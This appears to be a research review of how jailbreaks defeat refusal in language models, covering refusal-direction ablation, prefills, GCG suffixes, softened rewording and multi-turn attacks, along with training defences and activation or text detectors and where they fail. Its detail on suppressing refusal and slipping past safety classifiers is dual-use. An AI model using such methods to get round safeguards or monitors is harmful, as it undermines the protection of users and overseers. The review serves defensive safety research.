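Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, measured the refusal direction in the final layer of Llama-3-8B during a multi-turn attack. The reading fell from 2.35 for the plain harmful request to 0.13 after the first turn, 0.08 after the second and about zero after the third. They attribute the drop to the model conditioning on its own compliant answers, but about 94% of it came with the first turn, before such answers could accumulate.

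The opening message was also milder than the plain request, so its wording may explain some of that first drop. The final-layer reading may reflect little more than the opening words of a refusal, although Li and colleagues found lower readings in earlier layers too.

Their experiments on the conversation's history are better evidence that accumulation matters. When they kept the final request the same but shuffled the earlier turns or removed some, the model complied less often. Inserting a refusal into the history also reduced compliance, most of all when it came late in the conversation or replaced the first scene. If the opening turn had simply switched refusal off, changes to later turns should have mattered much less.

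A reasonable interpretation is that a history of cooperative answers primes the model to give another, and that this priming weakens the refusal signal. But these experiments don't show that the weaker signal causes the model to comply. To test that, researchers could restore the signal to its level for the plain request and measure how often the model still complies after the same history.

For much longer conversations, the evidence is only behavioural. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had three open models talk to a persistent simulated user, played by another copy of the same model. Each conversation started with one of two harmful requests. A safety classifier judged 85% to 100% of the first answers safe, but only 15% to 44% of the 51st answers, at message 101.

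The simulated user's messages generally became safer over the same period, so the decline probably didn't come from increasingly harmful requests. Salmani and Lewis point out, though, that a message that looks safe on its own can continue an earlier harmful request. They suggest that the model's earlier concessions stay in the context and make further ones more likely. This is the priming account, but without internal measurements they can't rule out that refusal fades for some other reason.

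### When the first tokens are thoughts

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its answer, so it could decide whether to refuse before it starts the chain of thought, while writing it, or when it starts the answer.

To test whether the chain of thought affects refusal, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, gave four open reasoning models 1,946 harmful or borderline requests. For each request, they generated five chains of thought and five answers from each chain, and scored every answer from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance. In all four models, scores varied much less among answers from the same chain than among answers from different chains. The variation would have been the same if the thoughts made no difference. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation within a chain was only 0.003.

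The team then looked for when the outcome is settled. They selected requests for which different chains led to different outcomes, cut each chain after successive sentences, and had the model finish it ten times from each cut. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome gradually became more predictable. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which learned to reason by imitating a larger model's outputs, the first sentence often determined the outcome.

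Small differences in the wording of that sentence could change the score greatly. For one request, two openings with nearly the same meaning led to average scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 completions each. The same two openings led to averages of 1.00 and 0.13 in a second model that had learned from the same larger model.

This is a form of shallow alignment at the start of the reasoning instead of the start of the answer. The first sentence of the reasoning works like a prefill that the model writes itself. But the requests were ones that the model might either refuse or comply with, so the first sentence probably matters less for requests that a model nearly always refuses.

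GPT-OSS-20B may be different because it was trained to reason about safety rules, while the distilled models are not known to have had such training. The *SAVeR²* results for models trained to reason about safety fit this explanation. But GPT-OSS-20B is also larger than the distilled models, so this comparison can't show that training caused the difference.

Removing a refusal direction also works less well in reasoning models than in ordinary chat models. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that it increased harmful compliance in all four reasoning models they tested, but less reliably, and that it typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. Refusal in these models seems to be harder to separate from the rest of their reasoning.

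### A drop at the end of the thoughts

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, used a probe to track refusal through the chain of thought. They trained the probe on the model's state at the last token of refusals of harmful requests and of ordinary answers to harmless ones. In reasoning models that often comply with harmful requests, the probe's refusal score rose during the thoughts and levelled off at about the same height as in safer models. It then fell sharply at the last few tokens, which mark the end of the thoughts. The safer models showed little or no such drop.

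To find the cause, the team calculated how much each attention head, on its own, raised or lowered the probe's reading at those closing tokens. A few heads, mostly in the later layers, lowered it strongly, and the team call these refusal suppression heads. Switching off the most suppressive 3% reduced the attack success rate to below 10%.

The name implies that these heads suppress refusal, but the probe can't distinguish that from promoting an ordinary answer. Its single scale runs from ordinary answers to refusals, so either effect would lower the reading. The training examples also differed in subject as well as in whether the model refused, so the high reading during the thoughts might partly reflect their harmful subject rather than an intention to refuse.

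Another experiment points towards priming. When Yin, Leong and colleagues cut the thoughts short and made the model answer, the drop was smaller and the model refused more often. Something in the later thoughts therefore seems to help produce compliance, as a compliant prefill would. Testing whether the suppressive heads attend to that text would connect the two results.

The team also restored refusal by training on just the 700 examples with the largest drops. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, this cut the attack success rate on JailbreakBench from 32.0% to 5.0%, compared with 2.5% after training on the full set of about 40,000. The 700 examples worked nearly as well as the full set, which suggests that the model already had most of what it needed to refuse.

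The tokens that mark a model's thinking section can affect refusal even when the section is empty. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) examined a model with its thinking mode switched off, which leaves an empty thinking section before the answer. Some attention heads, mainly in the lower layers, focus on that section when the request is harmful, and intervening on them showed that they support refusal.

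*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found that the refusal signal in Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B weakened during an attack as the reasoning before the answer grew longer.

The late drop is also hard to reconcile with the finding that the first sentence can determine the outcome, since both studies include DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The first sentence may lead the model towards complying, with the probe detecting this only when the answer is about to start. The heads at the end could still be necessary for the model to comply, which would explain why removing them restores refusal. Alternatively, the two patterns may occur on different requests, because Yamaguchi and colleagues selected requests with mixed outcomes. Running the probe on pairs of chains that differ only in their first sentence would help decide between these explanations. If the readings separate immediately,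 the drop at the end is a late step in a process that began with the first sentence. If they separate only at the closing tokens, both chains can look equally cautious until the model is about to answer.

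## Training defences as tests of the two explanations

Head competition steering, attention damping and reinserted template tokens all intervene while the model runs. Developers can instead train the model to resist jailbreaks, and the two explanations predict that different kinds of training will work.

If jailbreaks work mainly by priming, the most useful training should teach a model to break off a harmful answer partway through. Strengthening refusal at the prompt should do little against prefills, because they make the model start partway through the answer. If jailbreaks work mainly by suppression, the most useful training should add backup mechanisms for refusal or make the refusal signal harder to weaken. That should protect against many attacks at once, including attacks not used in training.

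Training that strengthens refusal can also stop a jailbreak that only primes compliance, so a successful defence doesn't by itself show that the jailbreak works by suppressing refusal. A defence that stops one kind of attack but not another is more informative, because it shows that the two attacks don't depend on exactly the same weakness.

### Answers that turn back

Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to recover from a harmful start. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and trained the model to produce the refusal after the first k tokens of the harmful answer. Half the time k was 0, which is ordinary refusal training, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. They mixed in harmless requests with the model's original answers, so that it would stay useful. The training minimises

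0.2 × average of −ln P(refusal | harmful request, first k harmful tokens) + 0.8 × average of −ln P(original answer | harmless request).

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG suffix, same requests as the prefills | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |

The percentages are attack success rates. Recovery training cut the success rate of prefills by more than nine tenths, as the priming account predicts. It cut GCG's by between half and three quarters. If a GCG suffix contributed only an agreeable opening, the training should have stopped it about as well as it stopped prefills. The training only slightly reduced the quality of the model's answers, which judges preferred to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%.

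The protection fades in longer answers. Zhang and colleagues gave recovery-trained models harmful openings up to thousands of tokens long and checked the next 50 tokens for a refusal. After 500 tokens, the models refused only about 40% of the time, though ordinary Gemma-2-9B almost never refused at that depth. Qi and colleagues' training examples stopped at 100 tokens, and the models seem to have learned to stop near the start of a harmful answer rather than at any point in it. Further training on harmless instructions also weakened the protection. After 50 steps, the recovery-trained Gemma's refusal rate at 100 tokens fell from 90% to 10%.

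AutoDAN prompts succeeded 94% of the time on Zhang and colleagues' recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B and 92% of the time on the original, although recovery training should help against any attack once the model has started writing harmful text. An AutoDAN prompt stays in the context throughout the answer, so it may keep weakening refusal or encouraging compliance long after the opening.

Coalson and Hong measured the internal activity of a recovery-trained version of the same model. FlipAttack, which scrambles the word order of a request, succeeded 82% of the time both before and after the training. The attack lowered activity along the model's refusal direction by 96.4%. Restoring that activity reduced the success rate to zero, while adding a random vector of the same size left it at 80%. Suppression is a good explanation here because the activity measurably fell; the effect of restoring it would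 be weak evidence alone. However, the training may have had little effect on this model, since PAIR also succeeded about as often as before.

Coalson and Hong searched for new GCG suffixes against each trained model, which is a harder test than reusing old ones. Recovery training reduced GCG's success rate to below 9% in three of their five models. In Qwen2.5-14B, the rate fell only from 46% to 43%.

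### Why later tokens learn less

Lyu and colleagues trace shallow alignment to the size of the training signal, which is small wherever the base model already predicts the rest of a refusal well. Bach and colleagues emphasise token position more. The model's state at an early token affects every later prediction, so it receives a training signal from many parts of the loss. The state at a late token receives less because it affects few predictions, and Bach and colleagues argue that the long context before it dilutes the signal further. Mistakes at early tokens then accumulate, and the model has learned too little at later tokens to correct them.

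Tokens that the base model favours more than the safety-trained model does are doubtful signs of incomplete learning. Safety training has already lowered their probability, and any training that makes some tokens more likely must make others less likely, because probabilities add up to 1.

Recovery training also fits Lyu and colleagues' account better. After 40 tokens of harmful instructions, the probability p of a refusal is close to 0, so the training signal, 1 − p, is close to its maximum. If position were the main problem, examples that switch to a refusal this late should teach the model little, but training on 256 of them nearly eliminated successful 40-token prefill attacks. Lyu and colleagues propose a similar remedy, breaking the consistency of harmful text at arbitrarily late positions.

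Bach and colleagues' own training method works fairly well, whatever the right explanation. The model learns from a teacher whose logits are

1.2 × chat model's logits − 0.2 × base model's logits,

which exaggerates whatever safety training changed. A penalty also shrinks the logits of the 100 tokens that the base model favours most in harmful answers. Prefill success fell from 90.1% to 14.8% in Llama-3.1-8B but only from 85.9% to 44.3% in Qwen2.5-7B, and scores on general tests changed by about a point. In Llama-2-7B, GCG's success fell from 51.0% to 0.4%, against 1.6% for recovery training in the same comparison.

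*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* reached later tokens by training in stages, and the models also resisted prefills better.

### Learning to refuse without the refusal direction

Researchers can test the suppression account by removing the refusal direction during training and teaching the model to refuse anyway. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) were the first to do this, in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*. Every four training steps, they recomputed the direction at each layer from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. They removed it on some passes over harmful requests while training the model to refuse. On harmless requests, they removed nothing and trained the model to answer normally.

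The comparison is useful because another copy of each model was trained on the same requests and refusals with the direction left in place. These are the attack success rates for Gemma-7B.

| Attack | Original | Ordinary refusal training | Training with the direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 61.4% | 54.7% | 11.6% |
| PAIR | 38.4% | 29.5% | 8.8% |
| AutoDAN | 13.0% | 11.8% | 6.5% |
| Refusal direction removed | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

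The training protected against suffixes and rewritten prompts even though it included neither, as we would expect if jailbreaks work by suppressing refusal. A general increase in refusal doesn't explain the difference between the two trained copies, because they answered similar shares of harmful requests without an attack (5.1% and 5.2%) and of harmless requests with alarming wording (88.4% and 88.7%). The method needed only about 50% more forward passes than ordinary fine-tuning.

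The protection was less complete in other models. GCG still succeeded 13.3% of the time on Llama-3-8B and 16.6% on Mistral-7B. Some suffixes that still worked on Llama made the model switch to another language or to slang. Yu and colleagues computed the direction from ordinary English instructions, and they suggest that this is why those suffixes worked.

They conclude that removing the refusal direction is a general mechanism of jailbreaks, but they did not test prefills, the attack most likely to be an exception.

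### Two kinds of training, two kinds of attack

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, tested both kinds of training, together and separately. They computed the refusal direction once, then removed it at randomly chosen layers and token positions during training. For the recovery examples, they put 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. The table shows attack success rates on Llama-3-8B.

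| Training | Direction removed | Prefill | GCG | CodeAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 83.5% | 82.7% | 62.0% | 58.8% |
| Recovery examples only | 77.7% | 3.0% | 50.0% | 46.7% |
| Removing the direction only | 0.0% | 83.7% | 50.0% | 5.2% |
| Both | 0.2% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

Training on recovery examples stopped prefills but hardly affected attacks that remove the refusal direction, while training without that direction stopped the removal attacks but hardly affected prefills. If a prefill worked just by weakening the refusal direction, a model that can refuse without that direction should resist it. The model trained without the direction still complied with prefills 83.7% of the time, which is some of the best evidence from training that prefills work differently.

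It does not rule out suppression during the answer. Without recovery examples, every refusal in the training data came at the start of an answer, so any new way of refusing the model learned may work only there. A prefill would then bypass both the new way of refusing and the original one.

The GCG column suggests that suffixes can use both routes. Either kind of training alone left half the attacks working, while the two together left 2%. This is what we would expect if a suffix that can no longer suppress refusal can still prime an agreeable opening, and the reverse. (The GCG figures come from 100 requests, so the equality of the two 50% results may be a coincidence.)

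The difference between the two kinds of training may depend on how the training is done. When Coalson and Hong gave Llama-3-8B recovery training, removing its difference-in-means direction produced harmful answers only 2.0% of the time, compared with 77.7% in Xie and colleagues' test. But Coalson and Hong's trained model also refused 74% of harmless requests with alarming wording, up from 2%. It may have learned to refuse almost anything that looks suspicious, which would protect it against both attacks.

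Xie and colleagues also found that removing the direction increased over-refusal. Llama-3-8B wrongly refused 20.0% of harmless requests with recovery examples alone, 28.5% with their preferred amount of direction removal, and 49.5% when they removed the direction everywhere on every pass. At the preferred setting, the model's score for conversation quality fell from 6.9 to 5.9 out of 10, while its general knowledge hardly changed.

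The combined training also failed against some attacks. CodeAttack still succeeded 73.5% of the time on Mistral-7B. In Llama-2-7B, removing the original refusal direction no longer produced any harmful answers, but an attacker could still succeed 36.9% of the time by recomputing the direction from the trained model and removing that instead.

### Adding backups one round at a time

In February 2026, Coalson and Hong proposed repeating the search and the training. Their method, fail-closed alignment, runs for ten rounds:

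1. Search for a direction whose removal disables refusal in the current model, and add it to a list.
2. Train the model to refuse harmful requests while removing every direction on the list at once.
3. On harmless requests, remove nothing and train the model to keep its original predictions.

To remove k directions, they find perpendicular vectors of length one that span the same space, make them the columns of a matrix Q, and replace each activation h with

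h − QQᵀh.

With a single direction, this is the same edit that Arditi and colleagues used.

Across five models and six kinds of prompt attack, the average success rate fell from 28.4% to 1.6%, compared with 11.1% after recovery training and 3.3% after Xie and colleagues' combined method. The training did create backups, at least in Llama-3-8B, where removing all ten directions raised harmful answers only from 0% to 1%. In a version that removed only the newest direction in each round, the same test raised them to 97%. What produces the remaining refusals is unclear, because the last five directions were barely active on any prompt. Coalson and Hong suspect mechanisms that a single direction can't capture.

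Attacks on the trained model still lowered the refusal signal, but not enough to stop the model from refusing. AutoDAN and PAIR reduced activity along the first two directions by 53% to 58%, but along the next three by only 25% to 45%. GCG reduced activity along all five by 10% to 15%. This closely matches the suppression account, in which the model refuses as long as enough of the signal remains.

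When Coalson and Hong started each answer with 5 to 25 tokens of agreement, the defence lowered the average attack success rate from 49.6% to 21.7%. Most of the remaining successes came from Llama-3-8B, which still complied 83.5% to 87.5% of the time, so the other four models averaged about 6%. Yet Llama-3-8B resisted prompt attacks best, with an average attack success rate of 0.5%. It was also about as vulnerable to prefills as Xie and colleagues' version that trained without the direction but had no recovery examples.

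Two teams therefore found that Llama-3-8B can have effective backups for refusal and still continue a prefill. Results from the other four models show that this isn't inevitable. Their refusal signal may have become strong and lasting enough to outweigh the prefill. Measuring that signal in Llama-3-8B and one of the Gemma models during the same prefill would be a good way to test this explanation.

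The method kept general test scores within a point of the originals, but its effect on harmless requests with alarming wording varied by model. The share of these requests answered fell from 72% to 46% in Llama-2-7B and from 100% to 76% in Gemma-2-9B, but rose slightly in Qwen2.5-14B. That test has only 50 requests, so each one counts for two percentage points.

Adaptive attackers have often defeated defences that looked strong against fixed attacks. Coalson and Hong tested for this more carefully than most, optimising GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR against every trained model. They also tried up to 7,200 random variations of each request, which succeeded 14% of the time on Llama-2-7B, down from 98%. But they left the usual objectives of the optimised attacks unchanged. Wollschläger and colleagues have shown that a suffix search can also target a refusal direction, and a search that targets several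 refusal directions at once would be a harder test.

One of their comparisons weakens the case that backups are necessary. In latent adversarial training, researchers disturb a model's activations in whatever way most encourages a harmful answer, then train the model to resist. This reduced average attack success to 2.1%, not significantly different from 1.6%. But removing the refusal direction from a Llama-3-8B trained this way produced harmful answers 51.5% of the time, and 91.0% in Xie and colleagues' tests. So a model can resist most jailbreak prompts while its refusals still depend heavily on one direction. Perhaps this training makes it harder for prompts to suppress that direction but doesn't create an alternative to it.

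Ordinary training may concentrate refusal in one direction for much the same reason that it keeps alignment shallow. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) found that the training signal from the first token of refusals largely explains the refusal direction in OLMo-2 1B, a small open model. When refusals open with the same words, their training signals point in similar directions. More varied openings spread these signals out and can make refusal harder to remove. If this also holds in larger models, prefills and direction removal exploit weaknesses that both come from how developers write refusals.

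### Tying refusal to the recognition of harm

A backup for refusal is little use if nothing triggers it. *HARC* tries to strengthen the trigger by training the model to activate both its harmfulness and refusal directions on harmful requests.

For a harmful request, let h be the cosine similarity between the model's state and the harmfulness direction at the end of the request, and let f be the similarity to the refusal direction at the template tokens. The training adds the loss

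max(0, m − h) + max(0, m − f),

which is zero only when both readings reach a target m. For a harmless request, the loss is max(0, h) + max(0, f), which discourages any activity along either direction. The team applied the same losses to the average state over the first 32 tokens of the answer, using the separate directions they had found there. Two further terms train the model to write refusals and keep its answers to harmless requests close to the originals. As training changes the model, the team recomputes the directions every 200 steps.

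| Attack on Llama-3.1-8B | Original | Ordinary refusal training | *HARC* |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 47.0% | 4.7% | 6.0% |
| PAP (persuasive rewording) | 65.5% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| DeepInception | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| CodeAttack | 35.0% | 45.5% | 29.0% |

Ordinary refusal training on the same data achieved much of the reduction. *HARC*'s clearest advantage in this model is that it led to fewer refusals of harmless requests with alarming wording. The model refused 3.5% of these after *HARC*, compared with 23.9% after ordinary training and 10.9% originally. *HARC* also left its general abilities unchanged. In Qwen-2.5-7B, *HARC* stopped considerably more attacks as well, with an average attack success rate of 13.3%, compared with 25.7% after ordinary training.

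The team also applied the losses to only the prompt or only the answer. Each version reduced successful attacks about as much as the full method, though each worked best against different attacks, and the full method mistakenly refused the least often. Since training on the answer alone works, a refusal signal during the answer can be useful if it is strong enough early on.

The defence fails mainly on CodeAttack. Its training used plain harmful requests and no prompts like CodeAttack's, which the model represents much like harmless ones, so the training was unlikely to carry over to them. *HARC* instead attributes the failure to a weak training signal, arguing that these prompts barely activate either direction and that the gradient shrinks as activation falls. But the gradient of a cosine similarity is largest when the similarity is zero, so such prompts should produce a strong signal if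 they are in the training data.

Xie and colleagues' defence worked much better against this attack in Llama-3-8B, even without recovery examples. A model that has to refuse without its usual refusal direction must rely on other signs of harm, which may explain why the defence helps against prompts that never activate that direction. The comparison is rough because the models and judges differ.

*HARC* tests its defence against four attacks, none of which uses prefills or optimised suffixes, so it doesn't test the priming account directly. It also doesn't test the defence against attackers who know about the method. Someone with access to the model's weights can undo the protection by fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples.

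### Using shallow alignment for defence

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, accept that the first tokens control the rest of the answer, so they train the model to begin every turn of a conversation with a short assessment of what the user wants, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then its reply. In the simpler of two versions, reinforcement learning rewards the model when its final decision matches the known purpose of the conversation and a reply follows.

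The replies became safer even though the reward did not depend on their content. In multi-turn attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, the share of safe answers rose from 59.9% to 66.3% with the new format alone and to 90.4% after training. Even before training, forcing the model to write the decision to refuse produced a safe reply every time, so priming can also work as a defence.

The training greatly increased over-refusal. The trained Llama refused 20.4% of harmless requests with alarming wording, up from 10.0%, and 54.4% on a second such test, up from 30.0%. It was also less reliable against jailbreak conversations written by people, giving safe answers only 58.5% of the time.

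The reply depends on the decision, which would be a weakness if an attacker could write in the model's turn. The attacker could prefill the assessment and a decision to comply, and the model would probably continue from there.

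## Detectors and limits on who writes the model's turn

A prefill works only if the software lets a caller write in the model's turn, so a company that runs a model on its own servers can stop accepting prefills. It can also run a detector that blocks harmful requests or answers, though neither measure changes the model.

A prefill can't change what the model computed over the prompt, so a detector that reads those activations should catch prefilled requests as often as plain ones. Attacks that rewrite the prompt do change the detector's input. A detector that reads the model's harm judgement should miss attacks that hide the harm from the model, but it should still catch attacks that leave that judgement intact and only weaken refusal or make compliance more likely. Catching a jailbreak this way therefore rules out one form of suppression, failure to recognise the harm, but doesn't distinguish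 failure to act on that judgement from priming to comply.

A detector that checks the model's answer should catch harmful text whether the jailbreak works by priming a harmful answer or by suppressing refusal, because the text is harmful either way. Barring callers from writing the model's turn should stop prefills but not suffixes, role-play or rewording.

### A probe on the prompt

Kwon tested the prompt probe from the prefill experiments as a detector. With the prefill in place, the probe flagged every harmful AdvBench request and none of the ordinary instructions in the comparison set. Kwon notes that this measures only how well the probe separates harmful requests from harmless ones, with or without a prefill.

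The probe separates harmful from harmless requests less well when they are unlike its training examples. XSTest includes both unsafe requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. The unsafe requests got the average score of 0.49 mentioned earlier, and the harmless ones averaged 0.21. If we pick one request from each group at random, the unsafe one scores higher 79% of the time. With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe would wrongly flag 12% of the harmless requests. Kwon added a second source of harmful requests to the training data, which made the probe more sensitive but raised those false alarms to 64%.

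Harmful AdvBench requests had an average probe score of 0.983 if they contained alarming words and 0.982 if they didn't, so the probe does not simply react to such words. The model refused 59% of the harmless XSTest requests, far more than the probe would flag, so on these requests the probe's reading of the model is a better guide to harm than the model's behaviour.

### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues built a detector called Latent Guard that reads harmfulness at the last token of the request, before the template tokens where refusal seems to form. It compares the model's state at that token with its usual states for harmful and harmless requests. In a version that Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, built for a later test, the score is

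score = cos(h, a) − cos(h, b),

where h is the model's state, a is its average state for harmful requests, b is its average state for harmless ones, and cos is the cosine similarity. A request with similarities of 0.7 and 0.6 would score 0.1. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the system can cut off the model's response.

Zhao and colleagues report that Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier from Meta that reads the text of the request, was 17.8% accurate on persuasion attacks that had jailbroken Qwen2. Using Qwen2's own activations gave the 75% accuracy mentioned earlier, so on these attacks it was more accurate than using a model trained specifically for the task.

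The separation that Latent Guard relies on also exists in GPT-OSS, a newer reasoning model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found a cosine similarity of only 0.16 between the model's harmfulness and refusal directions. Harmful and harmless requests were about five standard deviations apart along the harmfulness direction.

### When softer wording lowers the harm reading

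A detector adds protection only on requests that the model would otherwise answer, and Karne found that detectors tend to miss these requests. Karne produced indirect, direct and blunt versions of 647 harmful requests from three public collections, keeping the aim of each request the same. Google's Gemma-4-31B answered 340 of the indirect versions at least once in eight attempts, compared with 71 of the direct versions and 12 of the blunt ones.

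Karne then ran seven detectors on the same requests, setting each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts. These are the results for the indirect versions.

| Detector | What it reads | Caught, if the model refused | Caught, if the model answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | Text | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | Text | 63% | 47% |
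| gpt-oss-safeguard | Text | 63% | 55% |
| Linear probe | Gemma's activations | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | Gemma's activations | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | Gemma's activations | 66% | 24% |

The detectors that read Gemma's activations did best on requests that Gemma refused, but did worse than three of the four text classifiers on requests that it answered. We would expect this if the activation detectors read much the same judgement that Gemma uses to decide whether to refuse, because both would then make the same mistakes.

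Karne's readings along the harmfulness direction support this. Gemma refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered softer versions of them. The harm reading was lower for the softer versions, by an average of 3.8 times the standard deviation for benign prompts, and the refusal reading was lower too. Softer wording seems to suppress refusal by making the request look less harmful to the model, as the hidden-word jailbreak did for its first few words.

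Softening the requests changed their wording much more than it changed what the model provided, so they were not simply milder requests that the model was right to answer. Karne had two automatic graders judge the answers against the original request, and both found at least one harmful answer for 297 of the 344.

The evidence from Gemma is still only correlational. Karne intervened in one of the text classifiers, Qwen3Guard, by adding the average difference between its activations for blunt and indirect requests. This raised the share of answered requests that Qwen3Guard flagged from 26% to 100%, with no change to the text. A random change of the same size had almost no effect. A difference computed only from harmless requests raised the share to 96%, so this classifier treats bluntness itself as a sign of harm. The same intervention in Gemma would show whether bluntness also drives its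 refusals.

These results can be reconciled with Kwon's, in which harmful requests scored just as high without alarming words. Karne varied how plainly a request stated its aim, and an AdvBench request can state its aim plainly without using those words. The contrast with Zhao and colleagues' persuasion result is harder to explain. Part of the reason may be that Zhao and colleagues used different models and attacks, or that Karne set a strict limit on false alarms. The strict limit can't be the whole reason, because even with 10% false alarms, about half of the indirect requests that Gemma answered still scored below the threshold.

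A detector can apparently learn to recognise the harmful aim behind the softer wording of these prompts. After Karne trained Qwen3Guard on all three wordings of both harmful and harmless requests, it caught 89% of the answered indirect requests in a held-out set, up from 24%. It flagged only 1.1% of harmless requests with indirect wording, but its false alarms on XSTest's harmless requests rose from 0.4% to 9.4%. The improvement in detection suggests that the original failure was a gap in training of the kind Wei and colleagues called mismatched generalisation.

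### Checking the answer while the model writes it

Zhang and colleagues used their reinserted template tokens to build a defence called Any-Depth Alignment, which has two versions. In the generative version, the software periodically makes a temporary copy of the unfinished answer, adds the template tokens that normally open the model's turn, and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If those contain a refusal, the software stops the answer and returns the refusal. Otherwise, it discards the copy and lets the model continue the original answer.

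In the probe version, the model writes nothing extra. The software processes the template tokens, and a linear classifier uses the model's state at those tokens to decide whether to stop the answer. The team trained this classifier on conversations cut off at 500 tokens of answer and tested it on harmful prefills of up to 2,500 tokens. It stopped nearly 100% of them at every length, across all the open models tested. The generative version did less well on models with weaker safety training.

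The table shows results for Gemma-2-9B. The first column of figures is for AdvBench requests with a 500-token harmful prefill, and the second is for harmless XSTest requests.

| Detector | Harmful answers stopped | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Template tokens, model's own refusal | 90.8% | 6.2% |
| Template tokens, probe | 100.0% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 94.6% | 1.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (IBM) | 99.6% | 8.6% |

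Without a defence, Gemma refused 0.4% of the time. Llama Guard 4 and Granite Guardian are separate models that read the request and the answer so far. Both easily detected the harm, as expected with 500 tokens of harmful text in the input.

The probe also worked against attacks on the prompt. With a check every 25 tokens, it reduced the average success rate of four attacks on Gemma-2-9B, including GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, from over 50% to 2%. Earlier evidence suggests that suffixes depend heavily on suppression and prefills mainly on priming, yet the same detector works against both. This fits the prediction for detectors that read the answer, but it also means their success can't help us choose between the accounts.

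When a detector checks the answer instead of the prompt, some harmful text may reach the user before the detector reacts. Designs also differ a lot in the time and memory they need. For a 10,000-token answer, Zhang and colleagues found that a separate guard model with 8 billion parameters needed nearly 500 milliseconds and 938 megabytes of extra memory. The probe needed about 25 milliseconds and 2 to 3 megabytes whatever the length, because it reuses what the main model has already computed.

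### Why the template tokens recover the harm judgement

Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that the model learns to gather evidence of harm at the template tokens because refusals in ordinary safety training nearly always come directly after them. This fits Zhao and colleagues' experiment, in which models refused much less when the template tokens were missing from the prompt.

Inserting the template tokens again repeats that step with more information, because the new tokens can attend to everything the model has written so far, while the original ones could attend only to the prompt. This would explain why harmful and harmless conversations become easier to tell apart as the answer gets longer, even when a disguised request made them look alike at the start.

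A probe on the last word of the answer does much worse than one on a template token, even though both positions can attend to the same text, and its readings become less clear as the answer grows. The model's state at the last word probably has more to do with how to continue the sentence. A template token has no sentence to continue, so the state there can hold more of a judgement about the whole conversation.

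Interrupting the text isn't enough to produce the effect. When Zhang and colleagues inserted a line break instead of a template token, a probe at that position was much less accurate. The token that names the model's role often gave the clearest reading. This comparison covers only the probe, so the interruption could still contribute to a refusal when the model continues writing.

In a DeepSeek model trained to reason, the probe version of the defence still stopped nearly all harmful answers, but the version that inserts tokens often failed to make the model refuse. The model's activations therefore distinguished harmful conversations from harmless ones without reliably producing a refusal. Other models show a similar effect after further training on harmful answers, after which the probe still stopped about 90% of 100-token prefills in Gemma-2-9B and nearly all of them in Llama-2-7B.

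Researchers could test whether the probe detects the model's judgement of the request or just harmful text in the answer by pairing a harmful request with a harmless prefill, such as Kwon's opening that promises a poem. If the probe still flagged the conversation, it would have to be responding to the request. If it didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because a harmful request followed by a poem is arguably a safe conversation.

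### Classifiers in commercial models

Karne notes that developers now use both text classifiers and activation probes in production. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, runs one classifier for biology and another for cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. When a classifier declines a request, the software tells the caller which policy area was involved, and the caller can retry the request with another model.

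According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), these refusals can arrive before the model has written anything or partway through an answer. The notes do not include catch rates, but a September billing change hints at how common false alarms are. Anthropic resumed charging for requests declined before any output in three categories, including biology, where it measures few false alarms. It still doesn't charge for the other categories, presumably because false alarms are more common there.

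Classifiers also make it harder to study jailbreaks using commercial models. If an attack on Claude Opus 5.5 fails, the model may have refused, or a classifier may have stopped a request that the model would have answered. Researchers who count harmful answers from the whole system therefore learn even less about the model's refusal signal than if they tested the model alone. They would at least need to separate refusals that the model writes from those that come with a policy label.

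### Who can write the model's turn

In 2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude’s response* still recommended prefills for skipping introductions, enforcing a format and keeping Claude in character during role-play. Prefills were already unavailable with extended thinking, the mode in which the model reasons before it answers.

Anthropic has since withdrawn prefills, starting with the Claude 4.6 models. A request to these or later models returns an error if it ends with a partly written answer, according to *Prompting best practices*, the company's current guide for developers. Earlier models still accept prefills, and the guide lists one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, as current. The number of models that accept them is shrinking, since Anthropic scheduled Claude Sonnet 4.5 for retirement on November 30, 2026, and the new Claude Haiku 5.5 can reject prefills.

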